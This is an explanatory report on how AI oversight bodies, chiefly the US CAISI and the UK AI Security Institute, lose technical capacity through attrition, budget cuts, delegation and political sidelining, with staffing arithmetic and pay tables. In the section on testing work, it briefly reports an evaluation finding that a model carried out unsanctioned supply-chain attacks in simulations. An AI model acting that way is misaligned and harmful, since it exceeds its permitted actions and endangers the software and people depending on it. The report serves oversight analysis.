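# How public AI oversight bodies lose technical capacity over time

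## What technical capacity is and how an oversight body loses it

Technical capacity is a public body's ability to understand, test and judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems without relying on the companies that build them. It takes people, money, equipment, access to the systems and institutional memory, meaning what long-serving staff know about earlier work and mistakes. The United Kingdom founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States also set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, in its Commerce Department. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has had a third name, abbreviated CAISSI, since autumn 2026. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces some of the rules in the AI Act. All three bodies are young and recruit from the same pool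 of specialists as the companies whose products they examine.

### What the work requires

Testing is the most demanding part of the job. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software on which other programs depend) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A finding like that requires access to the model, enough computing power to run it on many long tasks, engineers who can build a realistic simulation, and security specialists who can tell a working attack from a harmless imitation. The US centre does similar work under voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page published by its parent agency, the National Institute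 of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Oversight bodies also review the evidence that companies produce about their own systems. This takes less computing power than running tests, but more judgement. Staff who have run such tests know where they go wrong, and those who remember last year's submission notice what is missing from this year's. Advising ministers requires the same knowledge, as well as staff who can explain it and a minister willing to listen.

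Enforcement also requires legal powers and lawyers. National authorities under the AI Act must run regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the "very steep learning curve" these authorities face in combining technical, regulatory and fundamental-rights expertise.

The UK's AI Security Institute lists £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, and access to leading models before release. The institute has no legislative basis, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, so its early access to models depends on companies' continued cooperation. It could lose the ability to test models before release even if it kept all its staff and computing power.

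Capacity depends on the task, so a single verdict on whether a body "has capacity" is of little use. Nicholas Bednar, a legal scholar, insists on asking "The capacity to do what?" *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021* (Bednar, 2023) gives the example of the Federal Communications Commission, whose employees, about 1,500 of them, can regulate telecommunications but could not deliver the mail, while the Postal Service's 330,000 carriers would struggle to manage the radio spectrum. Bednar also separates capacity from performance. An agency may be able to do something but choose not to, lack the legal authority, or have more work than its staff can handle.

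### Five routes of loss

An oversight body can lose technical capacity in five main ways:

1. Staff leave for industry, where pay is higher. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds few fields in which governments face fiercer competition for talent.
2. Legislators or ministers cut the budget or the number of posts, often while the body's duties stay the same.
3. The body hands work to the firms it regulates, a practice known as delegation, and its own staff stop practising the skill.
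4. Decisions move elsewhere, or superiors suppress findings, so that expertise no longer affects anything.
5. The technology outruns what the staff know, even if nobody leaves.

Rena Steinzor and Sidney Shapiro, writing about American government, call the second route "hollowing out". The Center for Progressive Reform's *Bad Times for Good Government* explains the term as resources eroding while responsibilities stay the same. This is easy to miss because the body still exists and still has its mandate.

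The fifth is specific to fast-moving fields. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, the UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* documents capabilities that exceed its evaluators' expertise. An evaluator who could not do a task unaided will have trouble judging whether a model has done it well, and hiring more people with the same expertise does not help.

One loss of capacity tends to cause another. A budget cut leaves too few people to run the tests, so the body accepts the company's tests instead, and specialists who joined to run tests look for other work. The US centre already shows signs of losing capacity in more than one way. It has stopped publishing its research and, according to two former officials, its staff now report informally to the White House (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

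Some scholars doubt that oversight bodies ever had much technical capacity to lose. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that regulators cannot gather the dispersed, changing knowledge they would need to govern a new technology in detail, that they end up relying on industry experts, and that courts applying general law do better. The argument is strongest against detailed rules written in advance. It is weaker against testing, because measuring what an existing model can do doesn't require forecasting where the industry is going. But the warning about relying on industry also applies to testing, and it matches the third route fairly closely.

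### What turnover does to experience

The attrition rate is the share of staff who leave in a year. It affects experience more than headcount, and a worked example with hypothetical figures shows why.

If an oversight body has 100 specialists and 25% leave each year, hiring 25 people a year keeps the number steady. But if everyone is equally likely to leave, 75% of each year's recruits remain after one year, 56% after two and 42% after three (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Once this pattern has settled, only about 42 of the 100 specialists have at least three years' service. If 10% left each year instead, about 73 would.

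Vacancies make the loss worse. Suppose the body has 100 authorised posts, a quarter of its staff leave each year, and each vacancy takes nine months to fill. If N posts are occupied, the average number of empty posts is 0.25 × N × 0.75, or 0.1875 × N. Occupied and empty posts add up to 100, so N = 100 ÷ 1.1875, or about 84.

| | 10% attrition | 25% attrition |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of stay | 10 years | 4 years |
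| Share of staff with three or more years' service | 73% | 42% |
| Posts occupied out of 100, three months to hire | 98 | 94 |
| Posts occupied out of 100, six months to hire | 95 | 89 |
| Posts occupied out of 100, nine months to hire | 93 | 84 |
| Experienced specialists per 100 posts, nine months to hire | 68 | 36 |

Nine months is a pessimistic assumption for some posts and a fair one for others. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, found in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that even the US government's expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to over a year.

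The assumption that everyone is equally likely to leave matters more. The experienced core is larger than 42% if most leavers are recent recruits who found the job a poor fit, but smaller if companies wait until specialists have learned the work before making them an offer. In the extreme case, where nobody leaves before completing three years and everyone leaves soon after, only 25 in every 100 staff have served three years at 25% attrition.

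Small bodies can also lose technical capacity by chance. The Institute for Law & AI reported that the US centre had slightly over 20 staff at the time of writing, and its interviewees said that people with deep knowledge of both AI and a second field, such as biology, are exceedingly rare. A team with two such people and 25% annual attrition has a 44% chance of losing at least one within a year.

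### Why officials become experts in the first place

Arithmetic of this kind assumes that experience accumulates by itself, but *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) treats acquiring it as a choice. Some of an official's knowledge, such as how the agency keeps its records or the details of its procedures, is worth much less in any other job. An official who spends years acquiring it loses most of the benefit if the government then dismisses her or ignores her advice, so she will not make the effort if she expects either.

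The formal model has two players, a legislature and an official, and two periods. In each period the legislature sets the official's discretion, D, which lets her choose any policy between −D and D. The outcome equals her policy plus a random shock, which stands for everything the legislature cannot foresee. The legislature wants outcomes close to zero, while the official prefers a different outcome. At a cost, c, she can acquire expertise, which lets her see the shock before she chooses a policy. After the first period she can leave for an outside wage, w, or try to stay at the government wage, r. An attempt to stay succeeds with probability ρ, which measures her job security. If she goes, a newcomer takes the post.

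Officials come in two types. "Zealots" care about policy outcomes, including after they have left government. "Slackers" care only about material rewards. The legislature cannot tell which is which. Because w is higher than r, slackers always leave after the first period, and they never pay for expertise. An expert zealot prefers to stay if

E(D₂) − [z × E(D₁) + (1 − z) × U(D₁)] > w − r

In this simplified notation, E(D) is the zealot's expected satisfaction with policy when an expert zealot decides with discretion D, and U(D) is her satisfaction when a non-expert decides. D₂ is the discretion of an experienced expert, D₁ that of a newcomer, and z is the share of zealots among possible recruits. The left side is her policy gain from deciding herself instead of leaving the matter to a successor, and the right side is the pay she gives up. Since the legislature in the model cannot pay bonuses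 for expertise, it can keep her only by giving proven experts more discretion, which raises the left side.

Tenure alone is therefore not enough. It gives a zealot more time to use her expertise, and Gailmard and Patty prove that the highest cost she will bear to become an expert rises with ρ. But a secure job without influence offers her nothing she values more than the outside wage. Influence without security is not enough either, because she may be gone before she can use it. In the model, both conditions are necessary and together sufficient.

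Only two outcomes are then possible. Under a "regime of clerkship", officials neither learn the job nor stay in it. Under "politicized competence", zealots, who care about policy, learn the job and make careers of it. The old civil-service ideal of a neutral expert who masters the subject and serves any government's wishes cannot occur, because officials without a stake in policy have no reason to master the subject. To get expertise, legislators must accept some drift of policy towards the experts' views.

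Expertise collapses when tenure is too insecure, government pay falls too far behind pay elsewhere, learning the job takes too much effort, or officials' views differ too much from the legislature's. It also collapses when almost every possible recruit is a zealot, because an official who trusts her successor to care as much and learn the job as well as she did can take a better-paid post with a clear conscience.

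For AI oversight, the most useful consequence is that two of the routes of loss are linked. Moving decisions elsewhere wastes the expertise a body already has and removes the reward that kept underpaid experts in their posts, so they are likely to leave even if budgets and salaries stay the same. Abrupt dismissals, such as that of the US centre's director within days of his hiring in April 2026, weaken the other condition, tenure.

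How far this carries over depends on the assumptions. Gailmard and Patty make four explicitly:

- the outside wage exceeds the government wage in the second period;
- expertise costs too much to be worth acquiring for one period, but little enough to be worth it for two;
- a slacker without expertise chooses the same policy as a zealot without expertise;
- newly hired zealots will learn the job whenever it was in their predecessors' interest to do so.

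Gailmard and Patty also assume that the legislature cannot punish officials for bad outcomes during the game, and that at least part of an expert's skill is useful only inside government. The last assumption fits AI least well, because skill in machine learning is portable and the labour market rewards it whatever a government does. They say that such skills fall outside their argument, and that their results hold as long as some of the expertise is specific to the job. Knowing how a particular company's evidence has changed over three years, or how to get a finding in front of a minister in time, is probably specific in this way. Their results also require that learning the job does not raise the outside wage so much that even slackers want to learn. Time spent testing frontier models for a government could well break that condition. Staff would then learn eagerly and leave, which is closer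 to the pattern studied in research on the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it oversees.

Evidence from real agencies gives the theory qualified support. Bednar used more than 190 million US personnel records to score the capacity of 261 agencies between 1998 and 2021. An increase of one standard deviation in an agency's structural independence from the president was associated with an increase of more than a quarter of a standard deviation in capacity. Neal Devins and David Lewis had found no distinguishable difference in workforce skill between independent commissions and other agencies, but they used a survey of federal executives, which measured perceptions rather than personnel data. Bednar's score also includes average salary, so an independent agency legally allowed to pay above the normal scale would score higher even if independence itself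 did not improve expertise.

Formal tenure is one way to make expertise worth acquiring, but perhaps not the only one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* describes how an expert named Uhler came to head the US Steamboat Inspection Service at the height of the patronage era. Politicians were filling the Post Office with loyalists at the time, but they took it for granted that an expert should run the inspection service.

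### Measuring capacity

Headcount is the easiest measure of capacity to find, but one of the worst. When Bednar ranked major US agencies by their number of policymaking staff, the order was almost the reverse of his capacity ranking. The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and other technical regulators were near the bottom, despite ranking near the top for capacity. His capacity score combines education, length of service, salary, the proportion of staff in policymaking jobs and their total number. It has some predictive value, since an agency scoring one standard deviation above the mean was 12% more likely to complete a pending rule at any given moment.

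Five figures would say more about an AI oversight body, and each has a blind spot.

Attrition is the first, provided someone records who left and why. The Partnership for Public Service's *Beneath the Surface* (2010) urged this when low overall rates had made federal managers complacent. Bednar notes that when the US Bureau of Land Management announced in 2019 that it would move its headquarters from Washington to Colorado, the headquarters lost 34% of its employees with over 25 years' experience. Staff told reporters that the agency then had difficulty weighing proposals. An average attrition rate would have hidden this loss of experienced staff, and averages also hide when people leave. Bolton and colleagues studied federal careers from 1988 to 2011 and found a stable civil service overall, but estimated that political factors raised turnover among senior career staff by 30.9% in some agencies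 during an administration's first three years.

The vacancy rate measures how far a body's staffing falls short of its own plan. The rate can improve without any hiring, because abolishing an empty post removes the vacancy. A hiring stop may not show up in the rate either. On a page updated on 30 September 2026, NIST (2026) described two of the US centre's teams as "not hiring at this time", which could mean they were full or had no money.

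Length of service is a fair proxy for institutional memory in an old agency. Policymaking staff in Bednar's data had served the federal government for 15.6 years on average. In bodies founded in 2023, nobody can have much more than three years, so it is more useful to count how many of the first recruits remain. The pay gap also matters, and should be measured as the difference between a specialist's government salary and what a company would offer the same person, including shares. Bednar tried versions of his salary measure that accounted for outside offers and found that they introduced more error.

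The last of the five figures is the share of work done in-house, meaning the share of tests behind a body's judgements that its own staff designed and ran. It is the only one that shows whether work has been delegated. A regulator could have no vacancies, low attrition and decades of experience while its staff did little except review the manufacturer's paperwork.

Written commitments are also distinct from technical capacity. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades national policies on a scale whose top score requires guaranteed long-term funding and plans for recruiting and retaining talent, so a country could earn that score before hiring anyone.

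### Why famous failures mislead

Much of what people believe about regulators and expertise comes from inquiries into disasters such as crashes and meltdowns. These inquiries produce thousands of pages of evidence and often find that the regulator had lost staff or relied on the industry. Agencies that had no disaster don't get such inquiries, so it is harder to know whether they had the same problems.

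A second hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 160 of 200 agencies lost specialists over a decade, and that disasters then struck eight of those 160 and two of the other 40. Someone who studied only the disasters would find that eight of the ten agencies involved had lost specialists, and might well conclude that the loss was the cause, even though the disaster rate was 5% in both groups.

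*Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster*, published in The Regulatory Review, summarises Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese's argument that lawmakers often enact hasty reforms after a disaster, and that these reforms can contribute to later calamities. In a separate essay, Coglianese calls for a sober appraisal of "what truly broke down" and adds that legislators can hardly shrink agencies' budgets and still expect them to find every risk among hundreds of thousands of businesses. Far fewer companies develop frontier AI, so an AI oversight body that misses a risk has less reason to blame the number of businesses it must watch.

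Carrigan later used a much wider sample to test a popular lesson from disasters, that regulators fail when they have several conflicting purposes. His book *Structured to Fail?*, reviewed for the Cato Institute, covers 144 federal agencies and 1,062 programmes over six years. Regulators with several purposes scored worse on the government's programme ratings, 32% below other regulators and 17% below agencies that do not regulate. The lesson held up in this case, but testing it required a sample that included agencies that had not had disasters.

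No comparable data set exists for technical capacity in AI oversight, and three young bodies are too few to make one. The evidence has to come from older cases. These should include agencies that kept their experts and had no disaster to make them famous, as well as bodies that closed before any disaster could test them, such as the Office of Technology Assessment, which was the US Congress's own source of technical advice until 1995.

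## The US AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration founded the US centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside an agency that works mainly on measurement and technical standards. The institute had no power to compel companies, but by early 2025 it had agreements with leading companies to examine their models before release.

In Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, the policy writer Dean Ball rated the institute's technical staff highly and thought it deserved more money. Ball wrote that most of the staff worried about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, although many people in Washington believed the institute existed to censor AI or make it "woke". That reputation put the institute at risk in January 2025, when the incoming Trump administration began to drop its predecessor's safety agenda.

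### Planned and actual dismissals in 2025

On the administration's first day, the federal Office of Personnel Management sent a memo suggesting that agencies consider firing probationary employees. These are newly hired career civil servants, people who have moved between agencies and some who have recently become managers. Agencies can dismiss them much more easily than other staff. According to Ball, almost everyone at the AI Safety Institute was probationary.

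On 19 February, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to fire up to about 500 probationary staff. Some had already received verbal notice, but officials had not settled the final number. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the institute as gutted. Two days later, Frazier's *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (2025) put the number of planned firings at 497 and warned that the institute would be left shorthanded.

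On 3 March the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about 15% of the number in the plan. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) linked 42 of them to the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American semiconductor manufacturing. Axios (2025) gave the same figures and reported that no technical staff were cut, but its wording leaves unclear whether this applied to all 73 people or only to the 42 in the CHIPS offices.

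In an essay that the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) posted on 6 March, Ball wrote that the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition". So the institute escaped the mass dismissal, though the reports don't rule out that it lost one or two of the 31 people who had no link to the CHIPS Act. They also don't cover anyone who resigned during the two weeks of uncertainty.

It is not clear why the department stopped at 73. A federal court in California had ruled that the Office of Personnel Management lacked the authority to order such firings, but the ruling named other agencies. One of the dismissed employees complained that NIST apparently thought the ruling did not apply to it. The office amended its memo on 4 March, the day after the dismissals, to say that it was not directing agencies to fire anyone.

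The episode exposed a weakness that any new oversight body in the US civil service would share. Employment protection grows with service, so the rules protect almost nobody at a body that has just hired its experts. In Gailmard and Patty's model, low job security alone is enough to stop officials investing in expertise. Frazier expected a similar effect on applicants, who might reconsider government work after seeing how easily it could end, but nobody has measured whether they did.

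### The first renaming

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new mandate. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger centre, describes the change as a turn towards national security risks and foreign AI. Stanciuc (2026) describes it in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* as a shift from safety to standards and innovation, alongside a wider loosening of federal oversight.

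Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models in 2026, as it had under Biden (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). The centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and one of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration expected the centre to take on more tasks: bringing AI experts into government, developing tests and standards, monitoring progress at home and abroad, and distributing its findings. IFP points out that the plan describes what agencies "should" do and does not bind them. The centre therefore had no legal duty to perform these tasks and no guaranteed budget.

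### Money and staff

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. This was part of $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST, which received $1.85 billion in total, according to a letter to the House appropriations committee from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a separate federal fund, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The loan predated the centre's first renaming, and its stated purpose was narrower than the Action Plan's list of tasks. IFP counts half of the loan towards each year, which gives the centre about $15 million for 2026.

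| Source of money | Amount | Fiscal year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | Up to $10 million | 2026 | Granted by Congress |
| Technology Modernization Fund loan | $10 million in total | 2025 and 2026 | About $5 million a year |
| President's budget request | $27 million | 2027 | Request only: $11 million base, $16 million expansion |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Not stated | Before a House committee in June 2026 |

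The bill in the last row is the latest congressional step that Transformer describes. The House Science Committee considered it in the last week of June 2026. Some members wanted a larger sum, but a procedural rule stopped them from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The bill had not passed when Transformer wrote about it in July. Even if it passed, Congress would normally still have to appropriate the money separately. In November, a month into fiscal year 2027, the Associated Press still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year, in a story carried by ABC News.

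The same story put the centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer had given the UK institute "almost six times" the centre's funding. The estimates differ because the first counts only the centre's $10 million appropriation, while the second uses the $15 million total that includes the loan. At about $1.30 to the pound, the UK institute's £66 million is about $86 million, which is 8.6 times the smaller figure and 5.7 times the larger. Since the loan covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026, one-eighth is the better guide to the centre's position now, unless other money has replaced the loan. According to IFP, the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK's spending as a share of the total government budget.

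The centre does not publish its headcount, but its budget gives a rough idea. IFP's cost model assumes a salary of $195,200 for each employee, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and a full cost of about $350,000. It adds 10% for overheads, then a further 18% of that subtotal for contracts, grants and computing. The number of people a budget can support is therefore

budget ÷ ($350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18)

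which comes to about 22 at $10 million and 33 at $15 million. The lower estimate is close to the "slightly over 20" staff that the Institute for Law & AI reported. Transformer's statement that the UK institute has more than three times the centre's staff is compatible with either, depending on whom one counts in London. IFP designed these ratios to cost a bigger organisation, and it warns that a flat salary overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. An estimate of between 20 and 35 people is about as precise as the evidence allows.

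The $5 million a year from the loan could pay for about 11 people, a third of the staff that $15 million would support. Because the loan is temporary, it is a poor way to fund jobs that take years to learn.

### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, became the centre's director in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, and calls Burns highly respected. Hiring a director from a company that the centre tests creates a conflict of interest, but the administration must have known about his previous job when he was hired.

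His successor, Chris Fall, held the post for about three months. His resignation became public on 20 July, and Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would be the centre's acting head. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

Around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the centre jointly, according to a Commerce Department official cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. If the official is right, Fall took over a centre with at least two supervisors outside his own department.

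### The halt to published evaluations

In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and did not explain why. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. That month the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

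Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, copied to Lutnick. The choice of recipients fits the report that the two White House officials already shared control. Budd (2026) asked that the centre be allowed to publish "to the extent possible" and to work alongside the NSA. He argued that open findings help American researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. His office released the letter on 30 June under the title *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*. By August others in Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

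There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a computer network could help an attacker do the same. Budd himself supported the NSA's role. But the halt also covered the centre's general assessments of models, and outside researchers can no longer check its methods or conclusions. Publication is also part of the job's reward for staff who came from research, though no survey shows how many of them mind the halt.

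The centre has still published some material since the halt. On 24 November it invited public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, and "uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from using it. Guidance on running tests is useful to other evaluators, but the public can't learn from it how a particular model performed.

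### The Mythos and Fable decision

Transformer argued in July that the centre had kept its expertise but lacked money, authority and influence. The best test of this came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most advanced models. Export controls restrict the supply of a technology to foreigners, but these effectively removed the models from the internet, according to the Axios report *Scoop* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026). The centre was part of the Commerce Department, and its main job was to judge what such models can do.

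According to Transformer, the centre had little to do with the outcome. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities, and his staff appear to have tested the model a few days before it went offline. The decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick was apparently less important. Transformer also cites a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the first discussions, which includes Cairncross but not Fall.

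Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Wiles who then pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access. The centre played a similarly minor part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

There is fairly good but indirect evidence that the centre kept its talent. It could apparently test a leading model at short notice, which takes skilled people as well as access. Its head of AI safety in July was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. Transformer reports that the centre is widely believed to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, and Ball had said much the same of the institute 16 months earlier. Both judgements rest on reputation, not on a record of who stayed. By November, ABC News was reporting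 that the centre had "experienced departures".

However, OpenAI's published safety information on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US centre. The centre may have had too few staff to find any, or it may have reported its findings only to the government. Bednar's distinction between capacity and performance applies here, because a small team can be excellent and still produce less than a team three times its size.

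The claim that the centre lost influence calls for more caution. Transformer was arguing for a stronger centre, and much of the story depends on reports of private conversations. The centre also tested the model shortly before the controls came in, so its results may have alarmed someone even if other people made the decision. The claim also implies that the centre once had influence over such decisions, but it never had the power to block a model, and none of the accounts describes an earlier case in which its advice decided whether a model stayed on the market.

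As far as outsiders can tell, the centre kept much of its expertise, but it never gained a secure place in decisions. In June it demonstrably lost its public voice, which had been its main way of influencing people outside the government. Its published evaluations had allowed it to influence companies, researchers and legislators without any legal power.

### Moving towards the White House

In September 2026 an executive order required the whole executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported the order and a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change probably took effect around the end of the month, because on 30 September NIST updated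 both its page about the centre and its general AI page, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*. Unlike the 2025 renaming, which came with a new mandate, this one seems to have changed only the wording.

On 12 October Reuters, citing the news website The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three unnamed senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By 8 November the arrangement looked looser, since the Associated Press's sources described only informal reporting to the White House. Neither report confirms that the three officials have moved.

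Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, although the ABC News story gives no example of this. Others argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos and Fable decision supports their argument, because it showed how little a technical team can do when decisions are made elsewhere. The UK institute, which Transformer considers more influential, has a chief technology officer who also advises the prime minister on AI. Gailmard and Patty's model also supports the argument, since influence is one of the two things that keep underpaid experts in government.

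The other is job security, where the White House's involvement has been less encouraging. It removed Burns after four days. On 19 November, five weeks after the news that the centre's officials would report to Cairncross, Isenstadt and Curi reported that he was leaving. They described his departure as amicable, but Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, wrote that the new chief of staff, Stephen Miller, had reportedly pushed for it on the grounds that Cairncross was unqualified. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over as acting cyber director. Wiles, who had coordinated the government's work on AI for eight months, had also left as chief of staff, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* described the gap these changes left. An oversight body whose influence depends on a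 particular official can lose that influence when the official leaves.

The centre could get more money, but there is no visible sign that it has. The administration had already asked for $27 million for 2027 before the plan to move the officials became public, so a lack of White House support was not the only obstacle, since Congress controls the appropriation. White House backing could still help, because NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70% of the agency's $1.1 billion research account, according to IFP, and could shift some of it to the centre without a new law.

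At the end of November, the centre was still working. But according to the latest reports, it had an acting director with another full-time job, one of its two White House supervisors had just left, and it was not publishing evaluations of individual models.

### Evidence for each route of loss

The best documented losses at the centre are that decisions moved elsewhere and that superiors suppressed findings. Several news organisations reported the halt to publication, and a senator protested against it. Accounts of the June decision agree that people outside the centre were in charge.

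The evidence on budget cuts is mixed. The planned dismissals of 2025 mostly did not affect the centre, and Congress has not cut the centre's appropriation in any of the accounts above. But the end of the loan would remove a third of the 2026 total unless something replaced it. The Action Plan added duties at the same time, so the situation resembles the "hollowing out" that Steinzor and Shapiro describe, even without a formal cut.

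Delegation is harder to establish. In September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not explained how it will check on them. This leaves more of the checking to industry, but it does not show that the centre's staff have handed over their own tests or stopped practising the skills involved. There is also no good evidence that the technology has advanced beyond what the staff know. The vulnerabilities missing from the companies' safety information could be a sign that it has, but a shortage of staff or a preference for secrecy would explain their absence equally well.

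The most surprising gap in the evidence concerns losses to industry, which people often cite as the main threat. Reports of departures from the centre include neither numbers nor destinations. The clearest recent move from government to an AI company was by Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, who left in June 2026 and joined OpenAI in October, but he worked for the White House, not the centre. Burns and Christiano had both moved from AI companies into government. Companies may well have hired some of the centre's specialists, since they pay more and want the same skills. In a staff of 20 to 35, even three or four such departures would be a serious loss, and the public data on funding and leadership would not reveal them.

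## The UK AI Security Institute, 2023 to 2026

The British government began with much more money than the US centre has ever had. In 2023 it put £100 million into a small group of specialists, the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. Ministers argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that governments could not make effective AI policy until they understood the technology better. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, an unusual position for an employer of more than 100 technical specialists.

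### Recruiting researchers into a ministry

The AI Security Institute says its founders designed it "like a startup in the government", and it is exempt from several civil service rules as a result. Its guide for applicants, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, sets out the hiring terms. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, while non-technical recruits must meet the usual nationality requirements. Technical candidates take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews. Some people join on secondment from other employers, and others have consulting contracts.

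Security vetting limits what open recruitment can achieve. The two lower levels of national security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten or more. A researcher from California can start on unclassified work in a job that doesn't need clearance, but may wait years to see the most sensitive material.

The institute also gives staff the freedom to pursue their own ideas without pressure to ship a product. They can publish their results and work with unreleased models. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind to become a research director at the institute and later its chief scientist, describes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) how this changed his mind. He had expected to give up technical safety research to advise on policy, because he believed that most of the useful research had to happen inside companies. He now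 calls that belief "a bad take". Companies have the advantage in work that requires complete access to a leading model's internals or training at full scale, but he thinks their safety teams choose from a fairly narrow set of strategies, which leaves plenty for others to try.

Influence was also part of the attraction. Within days of Irving's arrival, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. He also says bureaucratic friction has declined, because staff who use unusual freedom to produce results tend to receive more freedom. This is close to what Gailmard and Patty's model predicts. Irving was also using the essay to find his successor, so he had a reason to describe the job favourably.

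### Pay and the gap with industry

The AI Security Institute's technical posts are outside the pay framework that covers other digital and data specialists in government. According to the institute's job advertisement, *Expression of Interest*, each salary consists of an ordinary civil service base and a technical allowance. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The institute contributes 28.97% of the base, but not of the allowance, to the employee's pension.

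| Level | Total salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,613 |

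The allowance makes up between 39% and 50% of total pay. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the entire raise between them comes from the allowance. This lets a ministry pay a few specialists more without raising salaries for everyone on the same grade, but it also makes much of the specialists' pay depend on one exception. If a future government withdrew the allowance, a Level 7 specialist would lose almost half her salary. The pension is also less generous than it looks, since the contribution is about 15% of her total pay.

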